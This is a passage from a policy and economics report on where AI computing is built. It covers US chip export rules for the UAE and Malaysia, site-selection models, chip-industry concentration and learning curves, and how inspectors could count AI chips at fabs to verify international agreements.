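In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about 2 kW per chip, as in the first building at Abilene, they would need around 70 MW, just over a third of the first 200 MW.

A new rule removed most of this limit on 14 July 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that AI chips sent to the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list contains:

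- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

If the 270 days run from publication, G42's approval expires on 10 April 2027. To stay on the list, G42 must become a US company or apply for approval. It plans to become a US company with mostly US investors, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, still needs licences, but the department has promised to review its applications favourably.

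### Johor and the overflow from Singapore

Data centres used about 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020. The island has little land or renewable energy, and its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Approvals resumed in 2022 under strict limits, and four operators won approval for a total of about 80 MW in 2023. The government's 2024 plan allows for at least 300 MW more, which is less than half the size of the Abilene campus.

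Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore. A data centre 60 km from its users adds less than a millisecond to a reply, so most Singaporean customers would not notice the delay. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2025, developers had built or planned nearly 6 GW there, though only several hundred megawatts were operating.

**Power and water.** By early 2025 Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, had agreed to supply almost 6 GW to data centres, compared with a peak demand of about 20 GW across Peninsular Malaysia. Data centres often take years to use all the power they reserve, so the utility has some time to build power plants. Water may become a problem sooner. Johor already supplies Singapore with river water under a 1962 treaty, and its reservoirs run low in dry years. In November 2025, a state official said Johor would stop approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres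 because they could use up to 50 million litres of water a day. These tiers normally rate how well a data centre copes with equipment failures, so they are a crude way to limit water use.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, is a major data centre tenant in Johor. It rents space from specialised developers, some of which began as the foreign arms of Chinese data centre companies. Microsoft has bought land for its own cloud region, and Nvidia is working with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL on an AI data centre in Kulai.

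The United States worries that chips sent to Malaysia will end up in China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over about $390 million worth of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether that was their final destination. In November 2025, US prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 older Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced US AI chips since July 2025.

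Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips into China if they can use them in Malaysia. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, then trained AI models on about 300 rented servers. The US rule of 16 November 2026 targets this kind of use. If it bans such use entirely, operators in Johor may have to give up either their Chinese tenants or their US chips.

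### Choosing sites by least cost

Facility-location optimisation selects sites and decides which customers each one serves, at the lowest total cost. Suppose region i needs d_i megawatts of computing, and x_ij is the amount that site j supplies to it. The planner minimises

Σ_j f_j × y_j + Σ_i Σ_j (b_j + e_j + n_ij) × x_ij

where y_j is 1 if site j opens and 0 if it doesn't, and f_j is the fixed cost of opening it. The yearly costs per megawatt are b for building, e for energy and n for the network. The plan must meet two conditions:

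- Σ_j x_ij = d_i, so every region gets all the computing it needs.
- Σ_i x_ij ≤ K_j × y_j, so no site supplies more than its capacity K, and a closed site supplies nothing.

As an example with invented figures, suppose customers in Singapore need 300 MW. Opening a site in Singapore or Johor costs $40 million a year. Building and energy together cost $3 million per megawatt a year in Singapore and $2 million in Johor, and the link from Johor adds $50,000 per megawatt. Putting everything in Johor costs $655 million a year. If a law keeps 60 MW in Singapore, the planner needs both sites and the cost rises to $752 million. An export licence lowers K instead. If Johor could get only enough chips for 150 MW and Singapore had room for 80 MW, 70 MW of demand would go unmet at any price.

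In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to 149 countries. They estimate building costs in more than 4,000 regions, then choose sites for the data centres needed by 2030. Their model includes power grids, gas pipelines, water, land, fibre and the cost of borrowing, and adds a penalty for any data centre still waiting for a grid connection. They run it for 36 combinations of data centre growth and climate policy.

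If countries only expanded their own energy systems, 10–15% of the world's data centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving the work to places with spare energy would bring more than 95% of this delayed capacity online and cut construction costs by 44–47% compared with building power plants at the original sites. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from established hubs in the United States and Europe. Canada would receive 47% of all relocated capacity if demand grew slowly and 29% if it grew quickly. The other main destinations would be the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

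In Qu and colleagues' slow-growth case, construction costs fall from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, saving about $8 billion per gigawatt. These figures exclude servers and chips. Adding at least $20 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, in line with Epoch AI's figures, reduces the saving to about a fifth of the total cost.

The model also relies on assumptions about delay. It requires 5% of computing to stay near its users and lets a quarter of AI work go anywhere. Most of the rest must reply within 100 milliseconds. With the study's figures for fibre and processing, this allows a distance of

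(100 − 5) / (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

Abu Dhabi is about 5,500 km from London and 11,000 km from New York, so it could serve Europe but not the eastern United States. A limit of 50 ms would reduce the range to 3,750 km and rule out London too. Qu and colleagues find that under this limit the share of capacity still delayed rises by only about 3%, presumably because other sites can do the work instead.

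A more serious weakness is how the model treats electricity grids. It has detailed grids for 24 countries but treats every other country, including Canada, the UAE and Malaysia, as a single point, as if power could flow freely within it. This probably makes Canada look better than it is. Quebec, for example, has plenty of hydropower, but since 2023 large new users there have needed the government's permission to connect.

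### Why companies build elsewhere

Companies have so far built much more in the United States than the model would suggest. The country had over two-thirds of the capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, expect North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific to have more than 90% of leading companies' AI capacity. They study six US companies, so they would miss much of what G42 builds for itself.

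Qu and colleagues leave out data security and energy security, and they assume work can move between countries without legal limits. Accounting for security and legal limits would change the results for the Gulf and Johor more than for Canada, which needs no US licence for AI chips.

**Export licences** explain much of the difference in timing. Malaysia was not in any of the country groups that needed a licence for AI chips, so most companies, except those with a Chinese parent, could build in Johor without one. The UAE was in such a group until July 2026. Licensing also differs within the Gulf. Saudi Arabia has similar sunshine and plenty of oil and gas, but Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status.

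Sovereign funds make Abu Dhabi more attractive than its energy costs alone would. If a state investor accepts a return one percentage point lower on a $30 billion campus, the project needs to earn $300 million a year less, which is equivalent to cutting its electricity price by 3.4 cents per kWh at full load. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and cut its AI ties with China in return for US technology. A company that only compared sites would have no reason to fund data centres abroad to get permission to build at home.

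Data laws matter most for work Abu Dhabi could do for Europe. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose privacy rules it has approved, and the UAE has not been one of them. European customers can still send data there under special contracts, but hospitals and governments may prefer to keep theirs in Europe. Training on public text raises fewer of these problems.

Alliance politics decided when the UAE got its exemption. The Commerce Department cited the country's help in the US war against Iran as one reason (Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Critics also suspect private interests. Days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce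 secretary to testify about the rule (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). The White House denies any conflict of interest. The military explanation fits the timing better, since the UAE had lobbied for chips for years and got the exemption only after it joined the war.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war began in February 2026, when the US and Israel struck Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host US forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Also in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared regional sites linked to 18 US technology companies "legitimate targets", according to the Chinese financial news report *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (财联社, 2026).

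In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. In October, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

The UAE is reconsidering its plan for a single campus. Four people told Reuters that it will probably build a network of smaller data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase is expected to continue with extra protection. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan is to approval, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

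Spreading out the data centres means paying for more grid connections, backup generators and cooling systems, and makes it harder to train one model on all the chips. It affects the running of finished models much less, because each site can answer users separately. The dispersed sites would still depend on shared infrastructure. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE's head of cyber security said in November that protection must extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links. Cuts to cables in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic in September 2025.

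Even a small risk of attack can outweigh the savings from cheap energy. A 1% annual chance of losing a $30 billion campus is an expected loss of $300 million a year, which cancels out the benefit of a state investor accepting a return one percentage point lower. An attack is more likely to damage a few buildings than destroy the whole campus, but the wait for replacement chips would add to the loss.

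### Does hosting abroad extend US control or weaken it?

Supporters of exports argue that data centres abroad make other countries depend on US technology. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the UAE as a "trusted node" in the US supply chain. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and most companies on the approved list are American. G42 must also satisfy the Commerce Department again by April 2027 to keep buying chips without a licence.

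Some supporters add that countries will buy from Huawei if the United States refuses to sell. This argument was weak in 2026, when Huawei had no chips to spare for export, but it could become stronger if Chinese memory production grows.

Opponents of the exports argue that the United States can't fully control chips in another country. A host government could seize them, or a tenant could let a Chinese company use them. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 1 GW of IT power would run about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more computing power than all the AI chips that Chinese designers will produce in 2026. Exports also use up chips that US companies want, although many of the chips in Abu Dhabi will serve US companies.

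Smuggling is probably a smaller risk in Abu Dhabi than in Johor, because Stargate UAE has a few well-known operators and a fully equipped Nvidia rack weighs more than a tonne. The known smuggling cases involve resellers and servers that changed hands before installation. It is harder to detect a Chinese customer using the chips over the internet, because the chips stay where they should be and location checks would not reveal the remote use.

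The United States has the most influence before the chips arrive. Once they are running, the Commerce Department can block new deliveries and spare parts, but it can't easily switch off the chips already installed. G42 will still need newer chips every few years to stay competitive, so the United States would keep more influence by approving the later phases one at a time than by licensing all 5 GW at once.

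## How more efficient production changes concentration

More efficient chipmaking can concentrate production or spread it out. Each new process costs more to develop and equip than the last, which drives firms out of the market. Experience also gives the remaining firms lower costs than a newcomer would have. Since 2002, the number of companies making leading-edge logic chips has fallen from about 25 to three. But a remaining firm may sell enough to fill many fabs, and if it can copy its process to a new site without losing yield, it doesn't have to build them all in one place.

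### Fixed costs and the number of firms

In Cournot's standard model of competition, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on chips, and N identical firms supply them, each paying a fixed cost, F, to enter. A firm that raises its output lowers the price of every chip, including its own, so it holds back. The fewer firms there are, the more each one holds back and the higher the price.

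In this model, each firm keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying its production costs. Its revenue is S/N, so it has S/N² left to cover the fixed cost. Firms enter until that amount falls to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

If spending grows fourfold and the fixed cost ninefold, the number of firms falls to √(4/9), or two-thirds, of its earlier level. A market that had nine firms would then have room for only six.

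John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why fixed costs can rise with the size of the market. Firms choose how much to spend on research, and a bigger market makes it worth spending more to have the best product. Because fixed costs rise too, growth may not attract any new firms. This fits leading-edge chips well, because a firm that is late with a new manufacturing process loses orders, as Intel did when TSMC overtook it.

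The cost of building a leading-edge fab rose by about 11% a year in the 25 years to 2019, according to an academic estimate in De Maesschalck's *Is the era of general purpose computing over?* (2019). The economists Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. That is twice the press estimate for a TSMC 2 nm fab, possibly because "fab" can mean one phase or a whole site. F also includes the cost of developing the process, which a firm pays only once, however many fabs it builds.

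### From about 25 leading-edge chipmakers to three

Counts of leading-edge firms differ in whether they include companies that make only their own chips. SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin* counts only foundries, which make chips for other companies, so it leaves out Intel. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* covers all makers of advanced logic.

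| Period | Leading-edge firms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 25 | All chipmakers, industry counts |
| Around 2010 | About six | Foundries only (SVMI) |
| Around 2020 | Two: TSMC and Samsung | Foundries only (SVMI) |
| Mid-2020s | Three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel | All makers of advanced logic (Yole Group) |

Many firms left by selling their fabs. Communications of the ACM describes how GlobalFoundries took over AMD's plants in 2009, then bought Chartered of Singapore, and acquired IBM's plants in 2015. When GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, the fabs of three former competitors left the leading edge together. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government support, hopes to become a fourth leading-edge firm. In the model, a subsidy like this lowers the part of F that the firm pays itself, so the market has room for more firms.

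Rising fab costs can't explain the whole decline in the number of firms. They grew 11% a year, or about sixfold between 2002 and 2019. Even if spending on leading-edge chips hadn't grown, the model would predict a fall from 25 firms to about ten, but by 2019 there were only three. The cost of process development may have risen even faster than the cost of fabs.

The model also assumes equal firms, but chipmakers are very unequal. TSMC had 67.6% of foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2025, Samsung 7.7% and China's SMIC 6%, according to TrendForce figures in LaPedus's *TSMC Tops New Foundry Rankings, Samsung Loses Ground*. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. On that measure, the foundry market was about as concentrated as one with two equal firms. The gap is even wider for processes that use EUV. Tom's Hardware calculates that TSMC earned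 about $62 billion from 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2025, over 17 times the site's highest estimate of Intel's revenue from EUV processes.

Chip design has become less concentrated over the same period. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that computing is splitting into specialised chips because general-purpose processors are improving more slowly. Google and Amazon can design such chips without paying for a fab, but their orders go to the same few foundries, so more competition among designers has not led to more competition in fabrication. A white paper from ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, describes the risk that a company building a fab for its own products will overestimate demand and be left with an expensive idle plant. Foundries reduce this risk because they can fill the space with other customers' orders.

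### Why fewer firms can have more plants

In the earlier example, nine firms became six while spending quadrupled. Suppose each of the nine had one plant. If the whole increase in fixed cost came from developing the process, plants could stay the same size, and the six firms would need about 34 of them to meet demand. If it all came from larger, more expensive plants, each firm might have only one, for a total of six. Firms would have far more choice about where to build in the first case.

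TSMC is closer to the first case. Tom's Hardware reports that the company plans to increase its capacity for 2 nm and A16 chips by 70% a year through 2028. That would raise capacity from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 260,000 at the end of 2028. This is 13 times the 20,000 a month that TSMC first planned for Arizona, so the company could fill fabs in several countries.

Customers can also move between TSMC's sites much more easily than between companies. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that engineers design each AI chip for a particular fab process, and that designing a cutting-edge one takes a year or longer. Moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung would mean repeating much of that work. If TSMC runs the same process in Tainan and Phoenix, Nvidia can use nearly the same design at both. The redesign work therefore makes it hard for customers to leave TSMC, but doesn't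 keep their production in Taiwan.

Counting firms is easier than measuring how much capacity each place has. The OECD warns that commercial databases can classify the same fab differently. One may list a fab under 40 nm only, while another divides its capacity between 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm. Listing a fab only under its smallest size overstates capacity at that size and could make a place look more important than it is.

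### Learning by doing

Experience gives large firms another advantage. Engineers learn from each batch which settings cause defects, so a chip becomes cheaper as the firm makes more of it. Economists usually assume that unit cost falls by the same percentage each time total past output doubles. If Q is that output and c₁ the cost of the first unit, then

c = c₁ × Q^(−b)

and each doubling lowers the cost by 1 − 2^(−b). With b at 0.36, the reduction is 22%.

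*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated how the cost of making memory chips falls as cumulative output grows. The study used market prices and shipments by 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. It had no cost data, so it inferred each firm's costs from the price and the firm's market share, assuming that firms competed by choosing how much to produce. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, ranging from 10% to 27% across chip types. The savings come mainly from higher yield. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, compared with under 10% later.

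The study also estimated that firms learned about a third as much from each chip another firm made as from each chip they made themselves. But the rest of the world typically produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so each firm learned more in total from others' output than from its own. Foreign firms' output helped as much as that of other firms in the same country.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) covers the foundries that make logic and other non-memory chips. A February 2026 revision uses 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The estimated cost reduction per doubling depends on what kinds of learning the model includes:

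- 4.5% if a supplier learns only from its own output of the same process.
- 12.4% if it also learns from its other processes.
- 22.3% if it also learns from suppliers in other countries.

The estimate of how much suppliers learn rises when the model includes learning across borders, because late entrants start with low prices. Taiwan and Japan began making 90 nm chips at high prices, which then fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell more slowly. That slow decline implies that suppliers learn little, unless the model includes what China had already gained from Taiwan and Japan, which is reflected in its low starting price.

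Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out early subsidies as another explanation for China's low starting price. But they find the same pattern in other countries that entered late, which makes subsidies less likely to be the whole explanation.

| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and period | Memory, 1974–1992 | Foundry chips without memory, 2004–2019 |
| Cost reduction per doubling | 20% on average | 22.3% (95% interval 16.4–27.9%) |
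| Value of own output | 3 times that of another firm | About 7 times that of a foreign supplier |
| Learning from other generations or processes | Weak, found in two of seven generations | Each unit counts 18% as much as one of the same process |

The two studies agree closely on the size of the effect, but both infer costs from prices and neither covers the chips used for AI in 2026. They disagree about how much learning carries over from one generation to the next. Such learning helps an established firm stay ahead when the process changes, so the newer result fits TSMC's long lead better.

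A newcomer faces a large cost disadvantage even if it learns from the leader. Suppose the leader has made 16 times as many wafers with a given process as a foreign rival. By Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, the leader's costs would be 63% lower if neither firm learned from the other. Because each firm learns 14% as much from a foreign rival's wafer as from one of its own, the leader's costs would instead be 44% lower.

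A leading firm can widen its advantage by charging less at first to produce more and gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that typical prices would have been 9% higher in Taiwan and 2% higher in Japan if suppliers had ignored the value of experience.

Learning across borders also depends on whether companies are willing and able to cooperate. Equipment makers such as ASML and chip designers that order from several foundries may pass on what they learn at one foundry to another. US export controls have cut SMIC off from many of these contacts, which may be one reason for its low yields.

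### Whether a second site starts with the first one's experience

Learning by doing favours large firms, but it favours concentrating production in one place only if knowledge is hard to move. Irwin and Klenow found that firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, which casts some doubt on Marshall's idea that knowledge spreads best between neighbours. Goldberg and colleagues can't test the idea because their model treats each country as a single supplier. Neither study has data on individual plants.

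Suppose a firm splits its production equally between two sites. If they share no knowledge, each has half the experience, and with b at 0.36 its costs are 28% higher than those of a single site. If each site can use 80% of what the other learns, costs are only 4% higher. The case for a single site therefore depends on how well the firm can copy its process from one site to another.

Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who described in 1982 how plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, compared their yields for a memory chip in detail. Yields rose at both plants. Irwin and Klenow also cite a study of Japanese chipmakers that gives less reason to expect plants to learn from each other, because yields often depend on conditions in a particular plant.

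*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) adds that firms improve yields through deliberate engineering work, and that they lose some of the knowledge when they transfer a process from the plant that developed it. A second site therefore needs engineers who can repeat part of that work.

TSMC is starting 2 nm production at five fab phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung within about a year. Tom's Hardware suggests that this could speed up learning, because each phase produces its own data on defects and machine behaviour. TSMC has released few details, and all five phases are in Taiwan. Its Arizona plant is a harder test of whether learning carries over between sites. Goldberg (2024) notes that sceptics expected inexperience to hold the plant back, but TSMC reported early yields there slightly above Taiwan's.

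### Yield on a large die

Yield matters especially for AI chips because their dies are large. A 300 mm wafer fits about 64 whole dies of 800 mm².

For a large AI die, the formula used earlier for Huawei's dies, e^(−A × D), gives a yield of 45% at 0.1 defects per cm², or about 29 flawless dies per wafer. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67%, or about 43 dies. At $20,000 per wafer, the cost of a flawless die falls from about $690 to $465. For a die of 100 mm², the same improvement raises the yield only from 90% to 95%. A new fab with more defects than an established one can therefore compete more easily on small dies than on large AI dies.

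Designers reduce this disadvantage by making partly faulty dies usable. An AI chip contains many copies of the same computing unit, and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 of these units, but the standard server version uses 132.

The last column below assumes that these units cover 90% of the die, that a chip still works with up to two defects among them, and that any defect in the remaining 10% ruins it.

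| Defects per cm² | Flawless dies per wafer | Usable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 61 |

The fab with more defects gets a third fewer usable dies from each wafer without salvaging, but only 7% fewer with it. Salvaging therefore makes it easier to produce AI chips at new sites. It reduces performance somewhat, because even flawless dies usually have units switched off so that all chips sold under the same name perform alike. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies intact than the formula predicts.

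Better yields also reduce the number of wafers that customers need. Making 3 million accelerators a year, each with two flawless dies, takes about 17,000 wafers a month at the higher defect density and fewer than 12,000 at the lower one. If demand doesn't grow, sites have less work to share, and a second plant becomes harder to justify under Krugman's rule.

### Automation and the weight of local labour

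Labour is already a small part of a fab's costs, so automation could make high-wage countries only slightly more attractive. On the earlier assumptions, Arizona's higher pay adds about $600 to a $20,000 wafer. If automation halved the staff in both places, the difference would fall to $300, closing only about a sixth of a 30% gap in production costs.

In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) expect much larger changes in manufacturing generally. They argue that as robots become more capable, companies will give labour costs less weight and put factories near customers or cheap energy. The change would come suddenly, because a factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs parking, break rooms and shift schedules for the remaining workers. They estimate that robots would have to handle 90–98% of the tasks before a factory could do without these.

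This is a theory without data from chip fabs, and all three authors are affiliated with a robotics company. Fabs also differ from its example, garment factories. Chips are so cheap to ship that being near customers saves little, and fabs depend heavily on skilled staff. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that a substantial number of fab workers have engineering training, because running each process takes expertise and combining the processes takes even more.

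Fang and colleagues' own reliability formula suggests that those engineers would be hard to replace. If each step succeeds with probability ρ, a wafer gets through n steps without a failure with probability ρⁿ. Production in a modern fab takes about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if machines completed each step correctly 99.99% of the time, only about 61% of wafers would get through without a failure.

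Automation would probably help new sites more than established ones, because it would let experienced engineers diagnose faults remotely. TSMC says AI-assisted comparison of machine settings has cut the time needed to prepare new tools for volume production by more than 20%. That saving is useful in both Arizona and Taiwan, but could matter more where experienced staff are scarce.

### More wafers from existing tools

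Companies can also increase output without building a fab. Many machines process wafers in batches, but lithography machines handle them one at a time, so up to 25 wafers may have to wait. TSMC uses scheduling software to reduce idle time, and AI to choose machine settings and decide when to clean the machines' chambers.

These improvements keep production in the places that already have fabs. TSMC has not said how many extra wafers they provide. Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025 is roughly 133,000 3 nm wafers a month. A 10% gain would add about 13,000 a month, two-thirds of the output first planned for Arizona, and nearly all of the extra wafers would come from Tainan. TSMC would also get them sooner than from a new fab, because it would not have to wait for a cleanroom to be built.

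If every fab improved by the same percentage, each country's share of output would stay the same. But the extra output could take the place of a fab that TSMC might otherwise have built abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC expects its combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would roughly triple it. Much of this capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan, so the growth has probably made these processes more dependent on that city.

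Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, which should get each wafer through the fab faster but use the machines less efficiently. A newcomer might accept the higher cost because its engineers would see the results of each change sooner and could learn faster.

### More computing power per chip

A better chip design can provide more computing power without increasing the number of chips a fab makes. The number of wafers needed for a given amount of computing capacity is

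W = C / (n × Y × k)

where C is the capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), n the number of dies per wafer, Y the share that work and k the capacity of each die. Supplying 10 million H100e in a year with 43 good dies per wafer takes about 19,000 wafers a month if each die provides 1 H100e. If each provides 2, fewer than 10,000 are enough, and a fab half the size can supply the same capacity.

Epoch AI finds that the release price of Nvidia's flagship chips rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, although buyers got more computing power for each dollar. Part of the increase comes from the wafers. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* cites an estimate that a 5 nm wafer cost nearly twice as much as a 7 nm one. Progress that depends on newer processes therefore strengthens the few firms that can afford them, even though it reduces the number of wafers needed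 for a given computing capacity.

So far, demand has grown much faster than chips have improved. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, an average increase of about 80% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The periods differ, but these figures suggest that computing power per wafer has risen by very roughly 35–40% a year. Better chips have therefore slowed the growth in wafer demand, but TSMC still needs new fabs.

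Data centres can also provide the same computing capacity with less power. Colossus 1 had 139 MW of IT power for its first 100,000 H100s in 2024. At Abilene's late-2026 ratio of power to computing, the same capacity would need about 81 MW, which more local grids could supply.

The effect on fabs would be larger if each die provided 2 H100e. A fab making only 5,000 wafers a month could then supply about 5 million H100e a year, a quarter of the world's stock in March 2026, if it could get enough memory and packaging.

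## What inspectors could count at fabs and packaging plants

If governments agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the others have no secret stock of chips. Inspectors could gather much of that evidence by counting chips before they leave the factory. No such agreement exists as of late 2026, but researchers have published several proposals.

Production is a convenient place to count AI chips because it is concentrated. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. A secret fab would be hard to build, since only ASML sells EUV machines and a new fab costs about $10 billion or more. AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. They are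 much easier to hide once sold. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

### A draft agreement and a tracking scheme

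Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Its main rules on production are:

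- Monitoring begins at the fab and covers logic dies, HBM, packaging, testing and assembly. It continues until the chips are in a declared data centre.
- A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips.
- Members can usually sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both the United States and China. Members normally sell neither to outsiders.
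- The two governments can cap the number of AI chips produced each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing new chips.

Each government would also keep a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

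The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories to future annexes. Scher and Thiergart's earlier scheme supplies some of the missing detail:

1. Companies register their fabs and other important plants with a central authority.
2. Each company records where it stores chips and parts and to whom it passes them.
3. Inspectors visit fabs to audit stocks and check capacity. They also test a few randomly chosen chips against the approved design.
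4. Owners register their chips and where they keep them, and update the register after each sale.
5. At data centres, inspectors check a random sample of chips, while cameras and checks at the gates show whether any leave.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the ownership register could be ready within a year and the gate checks within two. For both estimates, they assume that governments strongly want the scheme to work.

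Inspectors could start with a list of the world's wafer fabs that the industry association SEMI already sells, which gives their locations and capacities and is updated every quarter. They would have less to start with for packaging, which the OECD has not yet added to its own database. Units could also cause confusion, because the OECD converts capacity to 8-inch wafers. A fab that processes 30,000 12-inch wafers a month therefore appears as 67,500.

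### What each stage would reveal

| Stage | What inspectors can count | What the count proves | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines and exposures | Upper limit on leading-edge wafers | Number of EUV layers, machine productivity |
| Wafers | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Upper limit on logic dies | Yields, die layouts, customers' orders |
| HBM | Finished stacks | Upper limit on accelerators with HBM | Memory yields, sales to each customer |
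| Packaging | Dies and stacks received, packages finished and scrapped | Number of accelerators assembled | Packaging yields, layouts of unreleased products |
| Final test | Working accelerators, each with an identifier | Number, type and speed of accelerators | Share of chips in each speed grade, launch volumes |

**Lithography.** Counting EUV machines gives only a rough limit on how many wafers a fab can process. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer 20 times could process about 53,000 wafers a year. ASML's delivery and service records would show where the machines are. Inspectors would need the machines' logs to learn how many wafers they actually processed, but those logs reveal much more about TSMC's process.

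**Wafers.** *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could work out a chip's performance from its design or by taking apart a finished one. They may not need to do either to tell AI wafers from phone wafers. A wafer holds about 64 AI dies of 800 mm² but more than 600 phone dies of 100 mm², and a camera can show the difference without recording the circuits. This would work less well if designers built accelerators from many small dies.

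High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has few uses outside AI and scientific computing, so each stack is evidence of an accelerator somewhere. Inspectors at the packaging plant can check whether the numbers of dies and stacks are consistent with the number of finished packages.

At final test, the manufacturer switches on each accelerator, and inspectors can enter it in the register. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could fake ordinary serial numbers. They suggest a secret key inside the chip or a physical fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences, which they think would take one to three years to develop.

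*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the access that lets a state prove it is complying can also make it less secure. The trade-off is probably worst inside the fab, where inspectors might see the manufacturing process itself. Packaging and final test are better places to inspect, because inspectors can learn how many accelerators exist while seeing less of how TSMC makes its dies.

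### A material balance for 100,000 accelerators

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it. For a fab, the gap is

gap = opening stock + wafers started − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock

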